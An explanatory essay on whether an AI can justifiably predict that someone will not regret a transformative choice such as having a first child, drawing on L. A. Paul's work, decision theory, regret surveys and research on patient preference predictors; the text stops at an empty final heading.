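# Can an AI justifiably predict that a person will not regret a transformative choice?

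## What does "you will not regret it" claim?

A transformative choice gives a person a new kind of experience and changes what that person values. The standard example is having a first child, and others include emigrating, joining the army and converting to a religion. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In the first chapter, Paul compares such choices to an offer to become a vampire. No human can know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and the friends who have accepted the offer all say they love it.

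People often say "you won't regret it" to someone facing a transformative choice. An AI system can now say it too, and it may have more evidence than a friend does, such as surveys of thousands of parents and months of conversation with the person asking. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on what the reassurance means, and it could mean several things.

Suppose Nadia, who is 34, cannot decide whether to have her first child. She has a partner and a job she likes. She asks an AI whether she would regret having a child, and it replies, "You will not regret it."

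### What makes the choice transformative

Epistemic transformation is learning from an experience what one could not have learned without it. The usual example is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. In a talk for Edge.org, Paul imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between ripe pineapple and ripe durian for breakfast. The traveller has never eaten durian, so cannot choose by comparing the tastes, and descriptions ("vanilla ice cream by a sewer") don't help much. One bite would show the traveller which tastes nicer, but would change very little else, leaving their friends, ambitions and politics the same.

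An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or values. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that, for most people, becoming a parent is both epistemically and personally transformative. A new parent has an experience unlike any earlier one, and may come to care less about a career or a pet cat. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) says that, strictly speaking, only experiences that are transformative in both ways count as "transformative experiences".

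Parenthood does not transform everyone. Pereira, in *Transformative Experiences*, stresses that no experience comes with a guarantee of transforming whoever has it, and Paul adds that a person cannot tell beforehand which group they will fall into. (Paul goes on to argue that nobody can rationally choose parenthood by picturing what it would be like for them, a conclusion many philosophers reject.)

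The change in values matters a great deal for regret, because what people regret depends on what they care about when they look back. McQueen (2017), in *When should we regret?*, calls this a person's "evaluative framework", the network of values, desires, beliefs and projects through which they make sense of their life. Someone who doesn't care about academic success is unlikely to regret not having studied harder. So a forecast about Nadia's regret at 44 is a forecast of how she will judge, with a framework her child has helped to shape, a decision she made before she had a child.

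### Regret and what resembles it

The regret that concerns Nadia is later wishing that she had chosen otherwise. *An encompassing account of regret* (Richardson 2025) defends a broader definition, on which people feel regret whenever they feel discomfort at how things are, or will be, compared with how they might have been. On this definition, one can regret the extinction of the dinosaurs. McQueen uses the narrower notion of agent regret, which concerns one's own decisions. Nadia needs this narrower notion, but it still leaves much unspecified.

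Regret can be a brief pang, as in Richardson's example of realising that one has bought train tickets for yesterday. A parent who is up again at four in the morning may feel something similar about having had a child, and no longer feel it by lunchtime.

A regret can also be a settled judgement. In *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done*, Holroyd sets out the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's account of "all-in" regret, in which a person feels bad about a past action and judges that, on balance, it should not have happened. Someone can "have regrets" without making that judgement, and even while being glad overall. The judgement can outlast the feeling. Richardson points out that people often truthfully say they regret something because they judge it regrettable, though they feel nothing.

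Some feelings of loss are hard to classify as regret. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whom Richardson discusses, once considered becoming a doctor or a poet. He does not think either life would have been better, but he feels a sense of loss when he thinks of them. Setiya hesitates to call this regret, while Richardson is happy to. If regret means wishing one had chosen otherwise, this feeling is not regret. Nadia may well come to feel the same way about the childless life she gave up, and under that definition her feeling would not make a forecast of no regret false.

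Regrets also differ in what they are about. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, distinguish regret about an outcome (the cancer came back), about the option chosen (a particular treatment) and about the process of deciding (too hasty, too ill-informed). A patient can have one of these without the others. Nadia might regret the injury that a difficult birth left her with but not regret having the child. Or she might be content with the choice but regret making it in a hurry to end an argument.

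Parents who regret parenthood make distinctions like these themselves. Ivanski (2026), in *I love my children but, if I could go back in time*, studied parents who regret becoming parents at all, which differs from regretting having spent too little time with one's children. Orna Donath's sociological study *Regretting Motherhood* also distinguishes regret about motherhood from regret about the children. It would be a mistake for an AI to infer "she will not regret it" from "she will love her child".

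Regret is also different from unhappiness. Nadia could be exhausted and miserable for years without ever wishing she had chosen differently, or she could wish it every day even though her life was pleasant enough. *Longitudinal links of parenthood regret and parental burnout* (Piotrowski, Mikolajczak and Roskam, 2026) treats regret and burnout as distinct conditions, although it also studies how each might contribute to the other.

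Regret is harder to distinguish from disappointment. Economists proposed that people feel regret when they compare what happened with what another choice would have brought, and disappointment when they compare it with what better luck would have brought. But Connolly and Reb report that the only direct test they knew of failed to confirm this.

Regretting a choice is different from having chosen badly. Connolly and Reb use the economist Robert Sugden's example of a party-goer who drives home drunk and arrives safely. The decision was terrible whether or not the driver ever thinks about it again, and they suspect that many such drivers don't, because people rarely look for faults in decisions that turned out well.

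A person may also regret a choice that was justified. McQueen describes Kim, a banker who loved finance at 25 and at 48 wishes she had become an environmental activist. McQueen argues that Kim should resist this regret, because her choices were justified given who she was when she made them. Even if McQueen is right about what Kim *should* feel, Kim does regret her career. The AI's answer to Nadia is about what she will in fact wish, so it could be false even if her choice was fully justified.

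### The forecast in full

A no-regret forecast is a stated probability that a person who takes an option will not regret it at a given later time. For Nadia, in symbols:

P(no regret at *t* | Nadia takes *A*, *K*) = *p*

Here *A* is the option (having a child), *t* is the later time, *K* is what the AI knows about her, and the upright bar means "given that". In words: the probability that Nadia, if she takes option *A*, will not regret it at time *t*, given what the AI knows about her, is *p*. The reply she actually got leaves out *t*, *K* and *p*, and doesn't specify the kind of regret. A complete version might run: "Going by what you have told me, if you have a child, there is a 90% chance that in ten years you will not wish, all things considered, that you had stayed childless." (The 90% is made up.)

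Whether a no-regret forecast comes true can depend on *t*. A forecast that Kim would not regret a career choice would have been right at 25 and wrong at 48. Parenthood might show the opposite pattern. An interviewee in the Irish Examiner's *Parental regret* suggests, as an opinion rather than a finding, that regret may be intense in the busy years and fade by the time a parent becomes a grandparent.

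*The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* reports that people who think back over the short term more often recall regretting things they did, and over the long term things they did not do. We should not assume that this general pattern holds for parenthood, but if it did, the odds of no regret would rise over time for those who had a child and fall for those who didn't.

"You will not regret it" can also be taken to mean "you will never regret it", which is a much stronger claim. Suppose the chance of no regret is 90% at each of three dates, say after one year, ten years and thirty years. The chance that Nadia has no regret at any of them could be anywhere from 70%, if different people regret the choice at each date, to 90%, if the same people regret it each time. If regret at each date were independent, the chance would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Never regretting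 the choice also requires having no regret on all the other days, so its probability may be lower still.

The kind of regret matters at least as much. *Regretting mother- and fatherhood in Switzerland* (Fritsch and Gilgen, 2026) found that 29% of mothers and 29% of fathers regret parenthood at least sometimes. *Parental regret in a population-based sample* reports that 11% of parents in a large German panel survey said in 2019/20 that they regretted becoming parents. The difference in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the surveys covered different countries and the Swiss one used a special technique for asking sensitive questions. Still, a parent who feels regret for a few weeks a year would count in the Swiss figure but might well answer no to the German question. If these figures were taken directly as Nadia's odds, her chance of no regret would be 71% based on the Swiss survey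 and 89% based on the German one.

Percentages like these are base rates, which give the share of a group that has a particular outcome, before considering anything else about the individual. The group that a forecaster uses to predict one person's outcome is called the reference class.

The predicted chance of regret can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example in its discussion of the philosopher Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Then 50% is the wrong figure for someone who intends to decline one. Nadia belongs to the class of all parents, the class of people who had a first child in their mid-thirties, and the class of people who hesitated for a long time first, and the rate of regret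 may differ in each.

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a forecaster is. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes happen, so about 90% of the predictions it gives a 90% probability come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to people who will have the outcome than to those who will not.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without separating people at low risk of regret from people at high risk. If 110 of 1,000 parents will regret having children, an AI that gives every parent an 89% chance of no regret is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast doesn't distinguish Nadia from the other parents. Another AI might give 700 of these parents a 98% chance and the remaining 300 a 68% chance. If 686 of the 700 and 204 of the 300 have no regret (890 in total, as before), this AI is just as well calibrated,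 and it also separates the parents by risk. Someone in Nadia's position would presumably like to know which group she is in.

A degree of confidence also differs from an outright belief. Someone who is 90% confident that Nadia will not regret having a child leaves open a one-in-ten chance that she will, while someone who believes it outright treats the question as closed. "You will not regret it" expresses an outright belief, so it is false if she later regrets her choice. That regret would not show that a 90% forecast was wrong, since about one in ten such cases should end in regret. Only a long run of cases can show whether the 90% was accurate.

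### Truth, justification and reason to choose

Even with every blank filled in, Nadia can ask three different things about the forecast.

One question is whether the prediction is likely to be true. If the German figure were right for people like her, an AI could tell every prospective parent "you will not regret it", without reading anything they had written, and be correct about nine times in ten.

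Another question is whether anyone is justified in believing the prediction. Being right is not enough, since that AI would have said the same to the tenth parent. Paul makes a similar point about people who guess how much they will value parenthood. They might guess close to the truth by luck, but that would not make the guess more reasonable. The AI and Nadia can also differ in what they are justified in believing. If the AI has excellent evidence that she cannot check, it has grounds for the forecast, but she has at most grounds for trusting the AI.

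The last question is whether the forecast gives her a reason to have a child. It could be true and well supported and still give her none. She might be just as unlikely to regret staying childless, in which case a high probability of no regret doesn't favour having a child. Paul's vampires raise another difficulty. Their friend may have every reason to believe that they are sincere and that he too would be delighted once he had joined them. But he would then have a vampire's preferences, and he is making the decision as a human.

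## Can anyone predict an experience the chooser cannot imagine?

Paul's argument about transformative choices starts from decision theory, the standard account of how to choose rationally when one does not know what will happen. A chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value (its "utility") and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

expected utility of an option = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

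The rational choice is the option with the highest total. Paul thinks people choose roughly this way in ordinary decisions but can't in a decision like Nadia's, because one of the *u*s is missing.

### Paul's argument step by step

Both Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, and Villiger (2024), in the survey *Transformative Experience*, reconstruct the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

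1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each outcome a value.
2. In choices like parenthood, a central part of that value is what it would be like to live the outcome. Paul calls this part the subjective value.
3. A person can work out the subjective value only by imagining the outcome, and can imagine only kinds of experience that they have already had.
4. Becoming a parent is a new kind of experience.
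5. So someone who has never been a parent cannot give parenthood a value, and cannot rationally choose it or reject it in this way.

Paul's argument depends mostly on the claim that the chooser cannot imagine the experience. In the Edge.org talk, Paul says that for someone who has never eaten durian, the value of tasting it is in a sense "not defined". The same goes for having a child. A parent's attachment depends on what the particular child is like, and that child doesn't exist yet, so people can't learn about that attachment by picturing themselves with a baby.

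Personal transformation adds another difficulty, because even someone who could imagine parenthood perfectly would be judging it with values that parenthood may replace. Paul describes a happily child-free person who places little value on parenthood now but would value it very highly after having a child. Under decision theory, people should act on their values, but this person could use either their current values or the ones they would have as a parent.

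The conclusion applies only to choices based on what the experience would be like. Someone who needs an heir, or more help on the farm, can decide to have a child for that reason. Paul also thinks that people can choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

Reuter and Messerli accept that nobody can know the subjective value beforehand, but deny that it is usually so central to the decision. They imagine a woman for whom her partner's wishes make up 40% of the decision, money 35%, and what parenthood would be like 25%. Her partner very much wants a child, so on his wishes having a child scores 1 and staying childless scores 0. Their finances are middling, so on money each option scores 0.5. Having a child then totals 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 before she considers what it would be like, and staying childless totals 0.175. If the remaining 25% went entirely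 to staying childless, that option would still reach only 0.425, so she can rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. In Reuter and Messerli's studies, people treated what an outcome would be like as one consideration among many.

Paul answers this kind of objection by saying that the unknown part could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. That cannot happen in the example above, given its assumption that the unknown part never counts for more than 25%.

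### What a forecaster needs to know

Most of the argument doesn't apply to an AI that answers Nadia, because the AI isn't making the choice. It has to estimate how likely she is to wish, ten years on, that she had stayed childless. The AI has never been a parent, but it doesn't have to imagine parenthood or give it a value to make that estimate.

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, considers a man, blind from birth, who wants an operation that would let him see. Even if someone told him that green would be his favourite colour, he wouldn't know what seeing green is like. Paul uses the example to show that the man lacks something important, but it also allows that an outsider could predict his reaction to an experience he cannot imagine.

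In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) base an objection to Paul on the distinction between knowing what an experience is like and knowing how good it is for someone. Two people can taste the same sugar and disagree about whether it is nicer than salt. People can also judge experiences they have never had, and know, for example, that a year in solitary confinement would be bad. A dog that bounds along a beach with its tail wagging is obviously enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be that dog.

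They also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. "Qualia-ignorance" is not knowing what a particular experience is like, and "which-ignorance" is not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Someone under a grey sky knows what it is like to walk home wet or dry, but not which will happen. Nadia may not know what it is like to regret having a child, but the AI only needs to estimate how likely she is to regret it.

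Dougherty and colleagues consider a simplified case in which half of the people who eat durian say they quite like the taste and the other half find it slightly nauseating. A forecaster who has never tasted durian can then give a newcomer a 50% chance of liking it. This forecast is well calibrated, but it is nearly useless to any one newcomer because it doesn't discriminate between those who will like durian and those who won't.

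Tasting durian would not enable the forecaster to predict whether a newcomer will like it. Chefs know exactly what durian is like for them, and they disagree about it as much as anyone. The forecaster lacks a fact about newcomers that correlates with liking durian. Such facts can exist even for quite unfamiliar tastes. Dougherty and colleagues point out that someone who has been revolted by every intensely salty food they have eaten will probably dislike Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and that one can work this out without trying any.

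Because the choice would change Nadia's preferences, she has to decide which values to choose by, while the AI has to predict which values she will have. It will go wrong if it assumes that she will keep her present ones. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, describes someone who values time with friends above time with family, and who would reverse that order after adopting a child. Judged by this person's present values, a life with a lot of family and few friends seems likely to bring regret, but it seems fine by the values they would have after adopting. So the AI needs evidence about how parents' values change, which a detailed description of what Nadia wants today cannot supply.

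### Asking people who have done it

People who have already had the experience are the obvious source of such evidence. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a free fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. It would clearly be rational to go in, even though nobody outside knows what happens in there.

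Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a similar case in which people who opened a mysterious box say it was amazing. They also seem to be living more fulfilling lives than before, which is another sort of evidence. A forecaster can check what people report against how they live.

In Harman's parenthood example, Cecile cannot imagine the devotion that parents describe, or the sleep deprivation. A trusted adviser tells her that parenthood is worthwhile for the vast majority of people, and that it enriches the lives of the vast majority of people with her personality and in her situation. Harman thinks that if Cecile has good reason to trust the adviser and these claims are true, Cecile can come to know them and can rationally have a child on that basis.

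An AI advising Nadia would be in the adviser's position. But Harman supposes that the adviser's claim about people like Cecile is true, and doesn't need to explain how anyone learned this. The hard part for an AI would be learning which of Nadia's traits matter and how people who share them have fared.

(Harman also doubts that parenthood is as hard to imagine as Paul thinks. She has a sister seven years younger and had loved a close friend's baby, and she reports that loving her own child feels much as she expected. She suspects that her case is not unusual.)

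Harman discusses two ways testimony can mislead. People may keep quiet about the bad parts, as they long did about postpartum depression. And parents who love their children may conclude that having them made their lives better, when all they really know is that they wouldn't wish the children away. Silence is the more serious problem for a forecast of regret, because if parents hide their regret, any forecast based on their reports will be too optimistic. Attachment matters less. A parent who is glad of her choice only because she loves her son still doesn't wish she had chosen otherwise, so the forecast that she would not regret it is true, even though it doesn't follow that her life went better.

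Sharadin argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that what an experience is like depends on what the person having it is like and on facts about the experience other than how it feels, all of which can be learned beforehand. If he is right, someone who knew enough about parenthood and Nadia could form reasonable expectations about how parenthood would feel to her. But they might need to know an enormous amount. Forecasts of next week's weather are often wrong, even though the weather also depends on facts that people can measure.

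In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) argues for using data from other people to make transformative choices. He presents his case as a debate with a vampire, and they disagree mainly about how much such data should inform the choice. In reply, L. A. Paul agrees that if research can show what makes people happiest, we should heed it. She adds that it may even show how a person will probably react and what they will say about the experience later.

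That concession covers much of what an AI needs, since a no-regret forecast is nearly a forecast of what Nadia would honestly say in ten years. Paul still objects to choosing on that basis. Even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy seemed happy afterwards, and experts therefore predicted that the next patient would be happy too, that would not be a good reason to have one. The example depends on the experts' prediction being right.

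### Putting the unknown value back into the sum

Pettigrew proposes treating the missing *u* as one more thing about the world that the chooser is unsure of. He imagines a coin bet in which heads wins him toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and tails loses him £1. He knows how much he would mind losing a pound, but not how much he would enjoy the toast.

So he splits "heads" into several possibilities: heads and he loves Vegemite, heads and he finds it tolerable, and heads and he hates it. Each has a known value, because the value is part of its description, so he only has to work out how probable each one is. He can list the possible values without knowing the taste, since utilities are only numbers, and he can collect evidence about their probabilities in the usual way.

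Pettigrew applies this to parenthood with an imaginary survey, in which 70% of parents give being a parent a high value and 30% give it a low one. Say that the high value is 10 and the low one is −5, and that Nadia values staying childless at 4. (These three numbers are made up.) If the survey's percentages are right for her, the expected utility of having a child is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

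which is more than 4. With these values, having a child comes out ahead whenever the chance of the good outcome is above 60%. She doesn't need to know whether her own chance is 68% or 75%.

The 70% is good evidence about Nadia only if the respondents resemble her. Pettigrew says that if he learned that their values differed drastically from his in every other sphere, he would stop relying on the figure. He takes this to show that he is using other people's answers to learn about himself, rather than deferring to the majority. Paul objects that such a choice would not be authentic, but this objection is about how the person chooses and does not affect the probability.

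Villiger has proposed two ways to choose rationally without knowing the exact value of an experience. One, in *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021), builds on Pettigrew and argues that some facts hold for every kind of experience, so a person always knows at least the general shape of the range of possible values. Together with knowledge of the familiar alternative, this can be enough to choose. For instance, someone whose present life is about as good as a life can be has little to gain from an unknown one and a lot to lose, and the reverse is true for someone whose present life is barely tolerable. Villiger uses this approach to defend staying child-free and gender transition as rational choices. It probably helps Nadia less, since she likes her life well enough and still can't decide.

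*Rational transformative decision-making* (Villiger, 2023) draws on the chooser's own history. Suppose Nadia wants a child. Each time she has badly wanted a big change before, such as moving abroad, she has found the new life good, and parents who wanted children report the same about parenthood. She can then infer that the expected subjective value of having a child is positive, though not how large it is. This limits the swamping that worries Paul. Nadia can rationally have the child if she meets a demanding condition, that the child's value apart from the experience is at least as high as the total value of any alternative.

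The idea is useful to a forecaster because how Nadia responded to earlier changes is evidence about her in particular. That evidence will be limited, since few people have made more than a handful of such choices by 34. The idea also applies only if she wants a child, and she isn't sure that she does. Even if she found parenthood good, she could still regret choosing it if she came to think that the other life would have been better.

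### "Maybe I am different"

Paul's main reply to the argument from testimony is that, in many real cases, people differ widely in how they value the same experience. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agrees with them that relying on testimony can be rational in the Mystery Closet and fifty-fifty durian cases. Reuter and Messerli quote a line from Paul's book: "current science doesn't pronounce on how you'll respond". On this view, data about large groups are too coarse to predict how one person will react. For example, Paul's vampires are supposed to live happily on animal blood, but a new vampire might find it disgusting and crave human blood.

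Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, regards this as a sceptical worry that would rule out far too much. Most people have never been mauled by a shark, and Paul seems to accept that they can rationally prefer not to be. One of them might be the exception who finds it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously, so Friedman asks why we should take the same kind of possibility seriously about having children.

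One answer is that a person is much more likely to be an exception about parenthood than about shark attacks. We have no reason to think that anyone enjoys a shark attack, whereas 11% of parents in the German panel survey said that they regretted becoming parents. The worry that Nadia will be an exception is therefore not mere scepticism. But a forecaster can still make a prediction, because giving her an 89% chance of no regret already allows for that possibility.

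According to Villiger's survey, Paul allows a choice to rest on science instead of imagination when the science predicts very accurately how good or bad the outcome will be for the person, as with refusing heroin. If high accuracy is enough there, then the objection to using data about parenthood is at least partly that the data are not good enough yet.

Dougherty and colleagues admit that the evidence about parenthood is often sparse or messy, and they borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should one be that the next thing will be toothpaste? Some philosophers think the right response is a range of probabilities rather than a single number. An honest forecast for Nadia might likewise be "somewhere between 70% and 90%". But the contents of the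 bag are hard to predict even though no new kind of experience is involved, so Dougherty and colleagues conclude that the novelty of parenthood adds no special difficulty to predicting it.

Novelty removes some of the best evidence, the person's own response to the same experience in the past. A traveller who loved durian on Monday will probably love it on Tuesday, and someone with one child has some idea of how she would take to a second. To predict how Nadia would take to a first child, the AI has to rely on other people's experiences and on her reactions to things that only partly resemble parenthood, such as looking after a niece. Losing that evidence may matter less than it seems to. Villiger's survey cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

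Prediction would be close to impossible for the first human to become a vampire, because there would be no other vampires to ask and little to compare the experience with. There is far more evidence about parenthood, which billions of people have experienced. But parents vary, so a forecast for Nadia has to be uncertain. How uncertain depends on how many parents come to regret their choice, and on whether an AI could learn anything beforehand that distinguishes them from parents who don't.

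## Does a personalised prediction reflect the person's own values?

An AI that Nadia has talked to for months has her messages, and with her permission it could also read her diary and browsing history. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that even a forecast using all this would not rest on what she herself cares about, and that AI therefore cannot make a transformative choice rational.

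In a transformative choice, a person doesn't know the value of one of the options, and Villiger thinks AI cannot supply it, though it can help with easy and hard choices. In an easy choice, such as picking a film, a person can in principle rank the options, and AI makes the ranking quicker and more accurate. In a hard choice, such as between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher, neither career may be better, yet the two are not equally good. Talking to an AI can then help the person find a reason to commit to one.

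He claims that the data the AI would need do not exist. He assumes an ideal AI, which draws correct conclusions from whatever relevant data exist, and users who can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are. His objection therefore doesn't depend on today's models being biased or making things up, and a better model would not resolve it.

### Other people's numbers

The AI might try to learn how much value other people found in parenthood and apply that figure to Nadia. These values are utilities, which are measured on an interval scale, with no natural zero or unit. Temperature in degrees is measured the same way. A reading of 20 is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, and we can convert between them only because we know two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water.

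Suppose a mother called Maria gives parenthood a utility of 80. By itself this means nothing for Nadia. Villiger, who takes the point from the philosopher Isaacs, says that a translation needs at least two "utility value anchors", which link two values on one person's scale to two on the other's. Imagine we somehow knew that a quiet weekend is worth exactly as much to Maria as to Nadia, and that a promotion is too. Maria puts them at 20 and 60, and Nadia puts them at 3 and 5. Then Maria's 80 becomes, on Nadia's scale,

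3 + (80 − 20) × (5 − 3)/(60 − 20) = 6

But it is hard to see how anyone could find out that a promotion matters equally to both women. Villiger concludes that such anchors do not seem to exist.

This is a problem for the calculation based on Pettigrew's imaginary survey, in which 70% of parents gave parenthood a high value. With that high value set at 10, having a child came to 5.5 and staying childless to 4. If what those parents call a high value is only 6 on Nadia's scale, the same survey answers give having a child a total of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.7, which is lower than the 4 for staying childless.

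Asking parents to rate parenthood in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", is more practical, but Villiger thinks it is too imprecise. The steps between ratings may not be equal, people may understand the words differently, and liking an outcome is only part of valuing it. The AI also can't infer preferences from choices, as a streaming service does. People who choose parenthood don't know beforehand which option is better for them, so their choice doesn't show that parenthood was better.

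A forecast of reported regret avoids much of this difficulty because each parent compares the options on her own scale. If Maria rates parenthood at 80 and childlessness at 50, parenthood still ranks higher however we convert her ratings to another scale. An AI can therefore count the parents who wish they had chosen otherwise without knowing how their scales compare. Villiger himself contrasts predicting values with predicting whether a released prisoner will reoffend, where an algorithm learns from past cases and produces a probability. Predicting whether a parent will report regret in ten years is the same type of task as predicting reoffending.

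Differences in how people use the word "regret" remain a problem, as they may have been in the Swiss and German surveys. A carefully worded question would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

A count of regrets also leaves out how strong they are, so an 89% chance of no regret doesn't show how bad things would be in the other 11% of cases. If Nadia wants to weigh a small chance of bitter regret against a large chance of being fairly content, she needs to know how bad the regret would be and how good the contentment would be, which raises the interval-scale problem again.

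### Baby videos and messages

Villiger develops his main argument against a system that bioethicists proposed for a different purpose. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, relatives often have to say what the patient would have wanted. If it is unclear which treatment is medically best, their guesses are only slightly better than chance. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that such facts are not the patient's own reasons.

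In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on text by or about the patient, which could include emails, blog posts, social media posts and health records. People could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments while they were well, or play games that make them trade one good against another. The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be.

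Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own writing might indicate that she would accept it. They claim that, with enough personal data, a prediction can be valid for S even if she resembles no one else.

Villiger denies that a personalised prediction reflects the person's own values when the choice is transformative. An AI might see how often Nadia watches baby videos on Instagram, what she has written about parenthood in her messages and diary, and how many photos she has taken of her friends' babies. None of this shows by itself how she would value being a parent. The AI also needs a generalisation, such as "the more someone watches baby videos, the more they will value parenthood". It can learn that only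 from other people who watched the videos and then had children, so Nadia's data merely put her in a narrower reference class.

The AI could instead generalise from Nadia's past alone. If someone has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, we can predict that they will choose vanilla next time. Nadia has never been a parent, but the AI might find that the options she wrote about most warmly in the past usually turned out to be the ones she valued most. If her messages about children are warm, it could predict that she will value having one. This prediction rests on her own values, but only those about things like flats and jobs. Villiger also doubts that the pattern would carry over to parenthood. He asks why warm messages should be a guide to its value if nobody can know that value beforehand.

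This creates a dilemma. The prediction rests either on values about parenthood held by people similar to Nadia, or on Nadia's own values about other things. Villiger also asks which she should follow if the two conflict.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a related dilemma for the medical case. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family would do better to read the message itself. They could see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which fine-tuning obscures. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data and may present the result in her tone. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds what the patient wrote and quotes it word for word.

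Such a tool could show Nadia everything she has written about children since she was 20, which might well help her think. But none of those messages can record how she will judge motherhood after ten years of it, whereas a message from S can record a preference about tube feeding that S already has. So Earp and colleagues may be right that a patient's own words can sometimes establish what she wants, and Villiger may also be right that Nadia's words cannot establish whether she will regret having a child.

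### What researchers have built

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply to their critics and report that they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. Some critics had argued that language models are too inconsistent, and too sensitive to a question's wording, to predict patients' preferences. Earp and colleagues agree that these are real weaknesses, but think only experiments can show whether developers can overcome them. Other critics wanted certainty that a prediction matched the patient's preferences, and Earp and colleagues answer that no human surrogate can offer that either.

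Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, helped to build the nearest thing to a P4. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build three models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a health record would probably contain, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. A model that has only demographic facts about a person, along with data about other people, can evidently predict that person's wishes better than their partner can.

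The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* is a language model that learns a person's priorities by taking them through medical scenarios. An early prototype agreed with its users 86.7% of the time, though the university doesn't give the number of users.

These systems predict what someone currently wants for an imagined situation. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes this from predicting the preferences of the future person, and cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Whether Nadia will regret her choice depends on the future person, so success at predicting resuscitation wishes is only weak evidence that an AI could predict her regret.

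In one respect, though, forecasts of regret are easier to test. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a researcher who plans to test such models on data from the Harborview hospital can check a prediction about an unconscious patient only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Even then, as Earp and colleagues note, the illness may have changed what the patient wants. But a researcher can ask Nadia at 44 whether she wishes she had stayed childless. Even if motherhood has changed her, her answer is still the right test, because the forecast was about the person she would become.

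### Accurate without being hers

Every prediction generalises, so generalising cannot in itself be a fault. Even the vanilla prediction assumes that the person's tastes will stay the same, and S's message is evidence only if people usually mean what they write. Villiger objects to generalising from other people, or from other parts of the person's life. That may matter a great deal to someone who wants to choose by her own values, but it needn't make the prediction less accurate.

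Suppose researchers followed 2,000 people who became parents. Of the 1,000 who had watched a lot of baby videos beforehand, 950 had no regret ten years later, compared with 830 of the 1,000 who had not. (These numbers are invented, but give the same 89% overall as the German survey.) If Nadia watches a lot of baby videos, the AI could give her a 95% chance of no regret. It could do so without any information about what she will value in motherhood or why the videos are linked to less regret. If the pattern also held for parents outside the study, the AI's forecasts would have both calibration and discrimination.

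When two sources disagree, the forecaster can also check how well each predicted regret in earlier cases, and combine them if that works better. Villiger's own 2023 proposal combined the chooser's history with other parents' reports. His doubt about warm messages is also partly empirical. People who write warmly about a prospect may tend to adapt well to new circumstances, in which case their messages would help predict regret even though the writer cannot imagine parenthood. The messages may also predict nothing, in which case the AI should ignore them.

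In response to the claim that only accuracy matters, Villiger supposes for the sake of argument that the AI correctly predicts both the value of parenthood and the change in Nadia's values. He answers that she would still be alienated from the person she would become. She would also still have to decide how much weight to give her present and future preferences, and he thinks AI cannot answer that question because it is about what she *should* do. These are objections to letting the prediction settle her choice. They are no reason to think that a forecast about regret would be false or badly supported, so Villiger could be right about rational choice and the AI could still have good grounds for its 95%.

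A forecast can also seem more personal than it is. Marchegiani warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether a P4's answer comes from the patient's data or from the model's general training. An AI that tells Nadia "knowing you, you won't regret it" may be telling her what it would tell any parent. Naming the group would be more honest: "Among parents who watched as many baby videos as you do, 95% had no regret after ten years." She could then ask how else those parents resemble her.

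### Talking to a future self

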